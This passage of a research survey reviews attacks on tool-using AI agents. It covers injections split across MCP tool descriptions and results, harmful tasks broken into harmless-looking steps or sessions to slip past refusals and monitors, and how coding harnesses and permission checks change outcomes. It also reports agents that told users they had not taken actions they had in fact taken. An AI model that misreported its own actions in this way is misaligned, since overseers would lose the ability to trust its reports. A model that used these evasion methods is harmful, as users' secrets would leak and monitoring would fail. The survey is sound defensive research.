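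*MCPTox* reports a similar result for a different model. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, the moved instructions had a success rate close to zero, compared with 41.8% for their own cases with reasoning on and 14% with it off. They suspect that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many loaded at the start. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP security, found that instructions in the results of MCP tools succeeded more often than instructions in web pages or third-party datasets. It suggests this is because models treat a tool's result as feedback that the system has already verified.

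Zhang and colleagues also tried defending the agents with a separate model trained to detect risky tool interactions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. Tasks failed partly because blocking a suspicious argument could leave a tool call incomplete. The detector did little to protect GPT-5, reducing its attack success rate by about 4 points and its task completion rate by 14.

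### Two channels at once

The figures for individual models do not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks in different channels reinforce each other. The combined attack in the table averaged 56.1%, more than either channel alone, but using only the more effective channel for each model would average 57%. The combined average is higher than either single-channel average because some models are weak in one channel and some in the other, so an attack that uses both succeeds against more of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, using both channels cut the success rate from 43.0% with the fake user message alone to 22.0%.

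A second combination paired the tool description with a false error message in a tool result. Its success rate averaged 52.9%, compared with 47% for the more effective single channel for each model. The gain is about what one would expect from giving the attacker two independent chances (52%).

In both combinations, each channel carries a complete harmful instruction, so a model can obey one and ignore the other. In GhostSplice, the model does harm only if it uses both texts. Repetition therefore makes an attack less likely to fail because the model overlooks a text, and splitting should make that failure more likely. If splitting still raises compliance, it must prevent enough refusals to make up for that disadvantage.

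In *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested finished coding editors, command-line agents and chat applications, including Cursor and Claude Code. Using tool descriptions alone to make an agent run an attacker's commands worked mainly on coding editors. Adding tool results as a second channel made the attack work on agents that had resisted it, including Claude Code.

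The test by Xie and colleagues is closer to GhostSplice than the combinations in *MCP Security Bench* are, but it also leaves the cause unclear. They added the tool result as a channel, which other tests found effective by itself for some models. They also describe malicious text in both channels rather than fragments that are harmless alone. Because they tested whole products, the outcomes depend on the harness as well as the model.

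Their work describes a mode in Cline, a coding agent, that approves safe commands automatically. The model itself decides whether a command is safe and fills in a field of the tool call that states whether the user must approve it. An attacker who gets the model to run a harmful command can also get it to mark the command as safe. Cline's check therefore lacks the protection against clever wording that fixed rules provide.

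### Does a plain form avoid suspicion?

The ASSET group attributes GhostSplice's effect to its wording. The group found that elaborate cover stories, such as claims about compliance or company governance, gave a model something false to question, whereas a plain template with blanks did not. According to the group, the model treats the theft as routine paperwork that a tool has requested.

The extra-field attack in *MCP Security Bench* offers some support. It also adds a field for the model to fill in without giving a pretext, and it had the highest average success rate of the twelve attacks. GPT-5 filled in the extra field in 98.8% of cases but obeyed the fake user message in only 0.3%. Unlike the field, which contains no claims, the message misstates who is speaking. However, in Zhang and colleagues' examples, the field is for the model's name, which a model has little reason to protect.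 The result shows that models readily fill in extra fields, but it doesn't show that they would enter a private key in one.

*MCPTox* gives mixed evidence on whether conspicuous wording makes a model suspicious. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with one of two openings added to the harmful instruction: a marker calling it important, or an order to disregard earlier instructions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the marker cut the success rate of changed-argument attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, which is consistent with suspicion. But the order, which is at least as conspicuous, raised the rate to 53.7%. Over all the models, each opening raised the success rate by between 2 and 3 percentage points, so most of these models apparently did not treat the wording as a warning sign.

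In GhostSplice, Sonnet 4.6 left out the obvious secrets but completed the rest of the form, so the plain form can't have hidden the problem entirely. The model may have checked each file separately without considering why a tool on someone else's server needed the project's source code. That would fit the group's description of the task, but a single case can't establish it.

The comparison between one piece and two does not test this explanation. A request can be plain and whole, or it can be split and still come with a cover story. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four versions of the same theft:

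| | Plain form | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| **One piece** | A single text names the files and the fields | The same text, with a false reason for sending them |
| **Two pieces** | One text has the fields, another names the files | The same two texts, with a false reason in one of them |

If the group is right about wording, the plain versions should succeed more often than the cover stories in both rows, and if splitting matters by itself, the two-piece versions should succeed more often in both columns. Both could be true. The Hacker News reports that the simplest lure was the hardest for models to question, but it doesn't give separate rates for plain versions and cover stories.

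The one-piece versions would also have to be tested in each channel that the split version uses, because Llama's and GPT-5's behaviour changed so much between channels. Another useful control is to put both fragments into a single tool result. If that worked as well as using two channels, the attacker would gain from dividing the instruction but not from spreading it over MCP. Testing each fragment alone would show whether either is enough. Without that test, we couldn't rule out that a model might be obeying the tool result that names the files and working out the rest from the form.

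How developers should train models depends on whether the plain wording or the split itself gets past refusals. If it is the wording, they could train a model to question any tool that asks for a private key, whether or not the tool gives a reason. If it is the split, the model has to learn to connect a field in one text with a file name in another before it decides whether to comply. In either case, the ASSET group recommends that the client treat a server's output as data rather than instructions, and stop values from one tool's output from passing unchecked into another tool's arguments.

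## Tests that spread a harmful task over steps and sessions

In GhostSplice, an outsider hides parts of an instruction in texts that reach the model together, and the user is the victim. An attacker can also split the task itself into separate actions or requests. The attacker is then often the user, who is entitled to instruct the agent and can wait for one step to finish before asking for the next. If the requests arrive in different sessions, two of them may never appear in the same context. This separation is what makes mosaic prompts so hard to filter.

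A permission check that asks the user to approve risky calls can stop an outsider's injection, but it fails when the user planned the harm, because the user will approve the call.

### Harmless steps in one conversation

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call causes harm. In one example, the user asks an agent to compress a patent application, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to free disk space by deleting all compressed archives. Each request seems routine, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy.

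Li and colleagues built 483 such cases in simulated banking, travel, office and other environments. They wrote the early turns in advance, ran the tool calls in the environment and gave each agent the resulting history. Another model, playing the user, then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, and could change its approach after each reply. Because the agents did not choose the early steps, the results measure how often an agent finishes a chain, not how often it would have gone along with the whole chain.

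| Agent | Success after one turn | Success after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-4.1 judged the outcomes, counting an attack as successful only if it reached the top of a seven-point scale of progress towards the harmful goal. It had the record of tool calls and results, which limits errors. But GPT-4.1 had also planned the attacks and played the user, so independently inspecting the final state would give better evidence.

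On the 390 cases from the four most complex environments, the chains succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single prompt aimed at the same final action. The refusal rate was 0.5% for both, so avoided refusals don't explain the 22-point difference. Li and colleagues count a refusal only when the agent recognises the malicious intent and explicitly declines. Most of the failed single prompts may have failed because no earlier steps had set up what the final action needed, and each had only one turn to work. So the experiment mainly shows that these agents rarely refuse a plausibly worded request, whether or not it is split into steps.

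Li and colleagues then tried four defensive prompts on GPT-4.1. The best one told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. It cut first-turn attack success from 87.4% to 58.6% and raised refusals from 1.9% to 29.8%. But by the third turn, attack success had risen to 86.7%, against 93.4% with no defence, and refusals had fallen to 5.8%. The simulated user could overcome most refusals by rephrasing the request. Li and colleagues did not measure utility, so it is unclear how many honest requests the prompt would make the agent refuse.

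### Files that outlast the conversation

In these chains, the agent has the earlier steps in its context. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that context in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their attack divides a forbidden task among several sessions. The harness wipes the conversation between sessions but keeps the files, so the agent that performs the last step works from files with no record of who wrote them or why. Lin and colleagues call this missing record the "provenance gap".

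The test compared the attack with direct requests and four other methods on 53 tasks. Two of the methods are established ways of getting past refusals: Crescendo, which escalates gradually over one conversation, and Tree of Attacks, which searches for a single wording that works. An attack counted as successful only if the agent accepted every step and the final files contained the forbidden result, so the success rates are execution rates.

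| Model | Direct request | Best other method | Split across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 56.6% (Crescendo) | 66.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.6% | 7.6% (Tree of Attacks) | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 35.9% (role-play) | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 58.4% (Tree of Attacks) | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 19.5% (role-play) | 31.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.4% | 52.8% (Tree of Attacks) | 37.1% |

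Splitting across sessions raised the average from about 8% for direct requests to 45%. The average gain over the best other method for each model was only 6 points, and splitting did worse than the best other method on Mistral Small. The paper's headline gain of "up to 28.14" points matches the split attack's lead over Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tree of Attacks beat Crescendo on that model, and the split attack led Tree of Attacks by 18 points.

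The definition of harm is a bigger problem. Each model's system prompt prohibited it from outputting any exact data value from its input files, but most of the tasks were things an honest user would want done, such as finding total spending in March or the best-rated hotel in Paris. A few were more sensitive, such as finding a security code in an email. The rates therefore show how often splitting a task gets a model to break a rule that forbids ordinary requests. A model that reveals a hotel's price this way might still refuse to reveal a password.

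Lin and colleagues also gave one version of the system a separate judge agent that could veto unsafe tool calls. The attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 79.2%, a difference of one task out of 53.

As a remedy, they suggest giving every file a provenance label that records the session, request and agent role that produced it. A monitor could then flag a step that combines files written for conflicting purposes. They did not build this, so their work does not show how much restoring provenance would reduce the success rate, or how many ordinary jobs that span several sessions it would interrupt.

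### FragBench and the missing refusal rate

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) starts from reports of 24 real cyber campaigns and divides each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments. The attacker sends every fragment as a separate request with no shared context. In 13 of the campaigns, investigators had directly observed the attackers using language models.

Mehta and colleagues report that a safety judge reading one prompt at a time does little better than chance on these fragments. This is because they built the benchmark with an automated rewriter that revised the fragments until such a judge accepted them, so the result doesn't measure how often refusals fail against split tasks. The judge's acceptance rate before the rewriting, about 60%, is more informative, because it means that splitting a campaign still left roughly 40% of the fragments too suspicious for the judge to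 accept. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often accepted fragments add up to a working attack, since Mehta and colleagues ran the fragments in a sandbox and repaired failures by hand.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gave agents 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then as separate subtasks written by GPT-4o, a comparison that *FragBench* leaves out. The leading closed models refused the whole tasks at high rates but very rarely refused the subtasks. Three safety classifiers, shown each subtask on its own, labelled about 97% of them benign. Unlike the *STAC* comparison, this one starts from requests that agents refuse, so it is better evidence that splitting gets past refusals.

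### Linking the sessions

Mehta and colleagues also trained detectors to find the attacks by linking sessions. The detectors treat each tool call or result as an event and connect events that share a session, a file, a web address or similar arguments. Seven detectors reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged events that really belong to an attack, with recall R, the share of attack events that the detector flags:

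F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so F1 does too. When Mehta and colleagues tested the best detector on one campaign at a time against all the benign events, its F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. Its accuracy stayed near 95%, which suggests that it wrongly flagged about 5% of benign events each time. If one event in 1,000 belonged to an attack and the detector caught every such event, a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

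The benign data may also have made the task too easy. The attack events came from tools that ran in a sandbox, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the benign logs, including the tool results. The detectors use request and response sizes and the number of failed calls nearby, so they could partly be separating real logs from invented ones. Mehta and colleagues found their first benign set almost trivial to separate because every chain contained only one session. They then matched the lengths and output sizes more closely, but acknowledge that other differences may remain. The training and test data also contain variations of the same campaigns. A harder test would run benign work in the same sandbox and keep some campaigns out of training altogether.

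### Whether a wider view restores detection

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, varied what a monitor could read while keeping the attacks the same. Their monitors are language models that score an agent's conversation for harm as it unfolds. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, covering split tasks from a hostile user and prompt injections from outside. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the benign conversations. The results below are for monitors running on Google's Gemma 4:

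| What the monitor read and rated | Split tasks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, rated for its overall intent | 95.6% | Could not keep false alarms under 10% |
| The whole conversation, rated for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

A monitor that read the whole conversation caught about 16 percentage points more of the split tasks at the same limit on false alarms. For injections, the benefit depended on what the monitor had to rate. The benign conversations in that test contained injections that the agent had ignored. A monitor that rated overall intent still reacted to the malicious text, and no threshold brought its false-alarm rate below 63%.

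A monitor's catch rate also doesn't measure when it flags an attack. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. For split tasks, the monitor rating overall intent flagged within this window in at most 16.6% of cases, and the one rating actions in 43.3%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag still prevents the harm, but it may interrupt a user who has done nothing wrong yet. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors rating its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested. Those flags don't count toward the 10% limit.

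Checking several sessions together brings in much more irrelevant text. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that read one session at a time with one that received every message from every session in order. Both lost about half their recall when the attacks were rewritten so that no single session revealed them. The second judge missed attacks even though the full log fitted easily into its context. A third design, which kept only the 50 most suspicious messages, held up better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and used judges from only one model family.

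Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they gave GPT-4o-mini the pooled requests from their split attacks. It detected 47.2% of attacks from the final pieces alone, but 26.4% from the full sequence with unrelated requests mixed in. The two conditions also differ in which pieces they include, so the drop can't be attributed to the unrelated requests alone. Lin and colleagues do not report false alarms for either condition.

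*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a buffer that stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious past prompts. The buffer helped identify harmful users even among many harmless requests, but an attacker who adapted to this selection could raise the false-alarm rate of every classifier tested. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

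That assumption can fail when an attacker uses several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) divided hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught almost every attack split within one context, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. It caught attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors and added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as benign traffic grew.

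Grouping requests by similarity works only if the attacker's requests resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else's. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where they don't. It used 91 harmful programming tasks, divided into pieces, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. The attackers could use accounts that the service could not link. The service's records would be identical whether one person was collecting all the answers or several strangers each wanted one of them, so no analysis of the requests can distinguish the two situations.

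Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. Within those limits, 97.6% of attacks succeeded against the best monitor. A monitor given perfect information about what each request provided stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of the matching harmless requests. A hypothetical monitor that was also told who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. On types of task absent from the monitors' training, at least 99% of attacks succeeded within the limits, and a single retry raised that to 100%.

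These figures depend on harmless requests that Sun and colleagues generated to match the attacks, so they do not estimate how often monitors fail in ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker combines the answers somewhere the service cannot observe, but in the attack by Lin and colleagues, the pieces stay in files that the agents share. The harness operator could record which session wrote each file, which would provide evidence that the requests alone do not contain.

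## Tests of the same model inside different harnesses

Coding agents such as Cursor, Codex and Claude Code can run the same model, but each surrounds it with a different harness of instructions, tools and safeguards. Researchers measure the effect of these differences by running the same attack on the same model in different harnesses. In some of these tests, a model that leaked secrets on every run in one harness leaked none in another. The reason is often unclear, because a harness can influence what the model decides or stop the decision from taking effect.

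### What changes with the harness

If the office assistant leaks the payroll file in one harness but not in another, the execution rates alone don't show whether the model declined or a permission check blocked its email.

At least four parts of a harness could produce such a difference:

- **System prompt.** One developer's standing instructions may warn the model about secrets or untrusted sources, while another's do not.
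- **Context layout.** Harnesses differ in which files, tool definitions and past results they load, and in what order.
- **Pause before execution.** A harness may hold a proposed call until a person approves it, or give the model another turn to reconsider.
- **Enforced denial.** Code in the harness refuses to run the call.

The system prompt and the context layout influence what the model decides to do, whereas an enforced denial blocks a call after the model has decided to make it. A pause can work either way, since the model may reconsider or a person may reject the call. To separate these causes, researchers need to log the calls the model proposes and change one part of the harness at a time.

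Replacing one commercial product with another changes many parts at once, including the channels an attacker can use. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that eight support MCP. Of these, Hermes supports nearly all of the protocol's features, including sampling, but OpenCode has switched sampling off. A malicious server therefore cannot deliver text to both in the same ways.

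Comparing harnesses also requires keeping the model the same. *HarnessSafe* (2026) compared seven harness configurations on 328 safety cases, and several configurations paired a company's harness with its own model. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 overall, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7. In a separate experiment, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code lowered the score from 58.7 to 51.0. This 7.7-point drop is about twice the 3.6-point gap between the two products, so the gap is weak evidence about their harnesses.

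### GhostSplice in coding clients

The ASSET group ran GhostSplice inside coding clients as well as through APIs. The Hacker News gives these results for the two models that changed most between settings:

| Model | Setting | Pieces | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Cursor | Not given | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | Not given | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Code | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | API, no client | One or two | 0% |
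| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cursor | Three | 100% |

OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and Codex, so running the model in its own developer's harness did not protect it. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is unlikely to be due to chance. With five runs in each harness, a split of five leaks to none would have a probability of less than 1% if the true leak rates were equal.

The Hacker News attributes the differences between clients to the safety controls around the model, but the percentages alone don't show which control was responsible. GPT-5.4 may have refused in Claude Code, or Claude Code may have asked for an approval that nobody gave. The server's text may have reached the model in a different form. GPT-5.4 may also have had trouble using the tools of a harness that Anthropic built for its own models. Researchers could test this last possibility by having GPT-5.4 fill in the same form with harmless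 contents inside Claude Code. If it succeeded, a technical failure would be unlikely to explain the 0%.

For Haiku, both the harness and the number of pieces changed. The three-piece version separates the list of project files, the assignment of files to fields and the tool that collects the files, delivering them over three interactions. Testing three pieces through the API and two pieces in Cursor would show which change mattered.

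### Ghostcommit and a refusal in words

In July 2026, a month before GhostSplice, the same group published Ghostcommit, an attack that splits an instruction between a text file and an image in a software project. The text file contains project conventions, which coding agents read when they start, and refers to the image. If the attack works, the agent copies the project's secrets into the code it writes during a later, unrelated task.

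Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Claude Sonnet model leaked the secrets in Cursor and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but refused in Claude Code. According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a post by a company that sells code review software, the group ran each combination ten times, and Sonnet did the same thing in all ten runs in each of these harnesses. If the harness made no difference, ten leaks in one harness and none in another would occur about once in 90,000 tries.

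The group tested eleven combinations of harness and model, and Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) describes the outcomes of ten:

| Model | Cursor | Antigravity | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Leaked | Leaked | Refused |
| Claude Opus | – | Wrote the secrets, then deleted them | Refused |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Leaked | – | – |
| Composer-2 | Leaked | – | – |
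| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Leaked | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | Leaked | – |

Malwarebytes and Hyrax both report the group's conclusion that the harness mattered more than the model. The table gives this conclusion limited support, since only Sonnet ran in all three harnesses. Every model tested in Claude Code refused, but all were Claude models. The GPT and Gemini models each ran in a single harness, so their results can't show the effect of changing it. Opus had the same final outcome in both of its harnesses because in Antigravity it deleted the secrets before it finished, though those runs still count towards the attempt rate.

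The results for Sonnet are good evidence that the harness changed the model's decision. In Claude Code, Sonnet responded that it would be inappropriate to steal secrets. The text file doesn't mention secrets, so Sonnet had presumably also read the image and connected it to the text. The harness therefore seems to have passed both fragments to Sonnet, and neither account describes the harness blocking a call that Sonnet proposed.

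Ghostcommit does not show that a permission check in Claude Code would have stopped the leak if Sonnet had not refused. Malwarebytes concludes that the coding tool and its permissions make the attack possible, but the part about permissions goes beyond these results. The system prompt or the context layout may have made Sonnet more likely to refuse, and the test design can't separate their effects. Such protection is still a refusal, which different wording or a new model version could remove.

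### The same setup instructions in two harnesses

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) ran a larger comparison using attacks that don't depend on split instructions. The attacker edits a project's documentation so that an agent asked to set up the project installs unsafe software. Bagmar and Saraf built twelve scenarios and ran them on nine harness-model pairs. A run counted as a detection only if the agent avoided or flagged the attack before installing anything, because malicious code can run during installation. They scored the runs mainly by checking which packages were installed at the end.

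In two versions of one scenario, the documentation sends the agent to an untrusted package server. The server's address is either on the developer's own machine or on the public internet. Two Claude models faced both versions in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent:

| Server address | Model | Detected in Claude Code | Detected in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
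| Local | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Public | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Public | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the local address, changing only the harness cut Opus's detection rate from 100% to 30% (p = 0.00011, the probability of a difference at least this large if the harness had no effect). In an earlier series in Copilot CLI, the rate was even lower, at 1 of 10 runs. With the public address, by contrast, Sonnet detected the attack only in Copilot CLI (p = 0.000011).

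The reversal involved a different model as well as a different address. Opus caught the public address in both harnesses, so Copilot CLI could not have improved its result. Across all the scenarios, Opus did at least as well in Claude Code as in Copilot CLI. Sonnet did not do consistently better in either harness. It caught a poisoned build configuration in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and none in Copilot CLI, but caught confusing package names in 37 of 60 runs in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI.

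Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's success in Claude Code to a pause before execution. Claude Code normally shows the user a command and asks for approval, and they argue that this gives the model a moment to act on its reasoning. However, their appendix states that every run was non-interactive, so nobody could approve or reject a command, and a person's approval can't explain why Opus did better. Installation commands could still run, since Claude Haiku 4.5 installed the package from the same local server in all ten of its Claude Code runs.

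The transcripts suggest instead that Opus refused because it decided to investigate the package before installing it. In the runs where it refused, it had downloaded and unpacked the package and found code that would steal credentials. It remains unclear why Opus did this in every Claude Code run but in less than a third of the Copilot CLI runs. The cause could be the system prompt, the tool definitions or a default setting, such as how much the model reasons before acting. The amount of reasoning made a large difference for one model in *MCPTox*.

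### Whether a system prompt could be enough

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Sonnet's better result in Copilot CLI to that harness's security-oriented system prompt. This is plausible, but testing it would require moving the prompt into Claude Code or removing it from Copilot CLI.

The researchers varied the security instructions in Codex while keeping the harness the same. The attack hid the address of an untrusted package server in a list of required packages. With no security instruction, three OpenAI models caught the attack in none of 15 runs. A general reminder to be careful raised the detection rate to 33%. More specific instructions about package sources raised it to 87% and then 93%.

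In the main experiment, also without a security instruction, the same three models caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs (30%). The rise to 33% may therefore be noise, but the rates for the specific instructions are far above either baseline. Wording alone can change a model's behaviour about as much as the harness swaps did. Differences in the system prompt would therefore be enough to explain the effect of those swaps, but this has not been proven.

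The instructions worked only against the danger they mentioned. Even with instructions about package sources, the models installed outdated packages with known security flaws every time. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet in Claude Code to check versions, its detection rate for one such package rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

The harness also affected what the model told the user after an unsafe action. In the main experiment, Opus installed the outdated packages in all 30 runs in each harness. It then warned about the flaw in 28 runs in Claude Code but only 15 in Copilot CLI. A researcher who counted warnings would have found a large difference in safety, although the model had installed the same packages in every run.

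### Adding a check that can say no

None of the four harnesses in the main experiment automatically checked package names, sources or versions. Bagmar and Saraf added such a check to Claude Code with a program of about 400 lines that inspects each installation command and can block it before it runs. The program enforces its denials, which a change to the system prompt would not do.

The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. One of these involved outdated packages, which every pair of harness and model had installed in all 30 runs. The program looks up known flaws in a database, so it doesn't depend on the model to check for them. It missed a scenario in which an error message recommends a package, because the package exists and nothing in the command shows that the recommendation came from an untrusted source. Every model had refused to install that package in every run, so the program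 and the models each caught a problem the other missed.

Ten out of eleven is optimistic, because Bagmar and Saraf built the program to catch these scenarios. The program also inspects only commands that call the Python package installer directly. In the poisoned-configuration scenario, the documentation tells the agent to run a build command, which then calls the installer. By the paper's description, the program would let that build command through and could catch the attack only if the agent issued the installation command separately. Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor rule out this kind of gap in coverage.

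In a rough test for false alarms, the program's name and source checks flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. This suggests that the checks would rarely interfere with the use of popular packages. A company's private packages could trigger more false alarms, since the program treats any server outside a short trusted list as suspicious.

### Changing one component at a time

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, avoided some of the problems of comparing products by building five harnesses for a simulated bank. The customers were ordinary or impatient but not malicious, so the study tested rule-following, not resistance to attack. Each of four models handled 156 cases in each harness, for 3,120 episodes in total. A case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and no forbidden ones.

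The basic harness was a loop in which the model calls one tool at a time with the bank's manual in its context. Three others made one change to this loop: they replaced the manual with a search tool, added a long customer history, or added a reviewer. The reviewer was a second copy of the same model that approved or blocked each message and each call that would change an account. The fifth harness, a pipeline, looked up the relevant facts in advance and had the model return a list of actions. The table gives the share of correct cases for all four models together, for the model with the largest difference between harnesses and for the one with the smallest:

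| Harness | All four models | Qwen3.8-flash-next | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tool loop | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Pipeline | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Manual available by search | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

Qwen's results differed by 11.5 points between its best and worst harness, enough to move it from first to last among the four models. The harness had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. The harness's effect therefore seems to depend on the model, but the direct test of this gave p = 0.07, meaning that variation at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if harnesses affected all four models equally. For this reason, Huyut calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

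The long-history harness changed only one part of the context. It added 80 harmless entries, which raised the share of episodes with a violation from 9.6% to 11.1% (p = 0.02). The effect is small, but only the model's decisions can explain it, because the simulated bank carried out every call that reached it. In the search harness, 11.5% of episodes had a violation. The rate was 17.1% when the model had not retrieved a relevant rule and 10.3% when it had.

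The reviewer was the only one of Huyut's harness changes that could block an action. It cut the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing the rate at which agents failed to do something required. It blocked at least one action in 14.1% of episodes, or about 88 of 624, but the number of episodes with a violation fell by only 20. Many of the blocks therefore either stopped actions that would not have led to a violation or occurred in episodes that had a violation anyway.

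The reviewer may also have changed the agent's decisions, because the harness returned the reason for each block and the agent could then try something else. One could separate the two effects by comparing the agent's proposals before its first block with the actions that finally took place. The reviewer was also a language model, so persuasive text could mislead it, and it could make the same mistakes as the agent. On the bank's 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, agents were correct in 67% of cases with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies of the model miscounted the days.

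Huyut's study also shows why an agent's verbal refusal is weak evidence of what it did. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had taken. For example, some agents processed a late loan withdrawal and then said the deadline had passed. A scripted follow-up message asking for an exception may have encouraged these denials, so the percentage might not hold elsewhere. Still, researchers who test a harness swap should inspect the files or the tool log even when the model says it refused.

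### When the choice of harness matters

Changing the harness can have little effect on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras tested six models, mostly on answering questions rather than taking actions. The share of safe responses was 75.9% when the models answered directly, 75.1% in a tool loop and 75.0% with several agents working together. It fell to 68.6% in a harness that divides the input into parts and combines the answers. Some models changed much more than the average, with accuracy on one benchmark falling by up to 38 points.

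*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. Weaker models did harm in every harness, while stronger models often did harm in some harnesses but not others. This is probably because changes in prompts and context have the most influence on a model that sometimes recognises a danger, and little on one that never or always does. Huyut's first pilot fits this explanation. Agents got at least 97% of its cases right in every harness, and differences appeared only after he made the cases harder.

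The explanation applies to harnesses that work by influencing the model's decision. A fixed check should help weak models at least as much as strong ones, because it doesn't rely on their judgement. Weaker models failed in every harness, which suggests that built-in checks did not cover most of the harmful actions in *V³AST-Bench*.

*ClawsBench* (2026) found a case where the harness's own safety code did seem to matter. In simulated office work, the rates of unsafe actions in Claude Code and Codex were within 3 points of the rates in OpenClaw, another harness. Gemini CLI differed by more, and an analysis of its source code traced the gap to a "fail-open" design, which lets an action proceed when the safety mechanism fails.

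Researchers can't inspect the code of closed products in this way, and *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons underrepresent these products. If a product allows a choice of model, researchers could still test it by replacing the model with a script that always proposes the same forbidden call. Because the script never refuses, any difference between harnesses would have to come from how they handle the call.

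## Experiments with permission checks on each tool call

Swapping harnesses shows that the software around a model matters, but rarely shows which part made the difference. Researchers can test a permission check more directly by switching it on and off while keeping the model, the harness and the attacks the same. Ideally, they would log every call the model proposes, the check's decision on it and what happened afterwards. Most of the experiments below record only part of this, so the block rate has to be estimated.

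### Suggested actions and authorised actions

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a check based on the difference between an action that some text suggests and an action that the user has authorised. A check can't simply reject every call that uses information from a tool result, since the office assistant has to find the account manager's address in a ticket. But if the ticket also contains a request to copy in an outside address, following it would add a recipient whom the employee never asked for. SARA is meant to allow the first use of the ticket and block the second:

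1. Before the agent starts, SARA turns the user's request into a contract. It lists the permitted operations, their scope (such as the recipients) and any arguments the user gave.
2. After each tool result, a separate model call reads that result without the rest of the conversation and looks for text that would prompt a tool call by itself. If it finds any, SARA records the suggested tool and arguments but blocks nothing yet.
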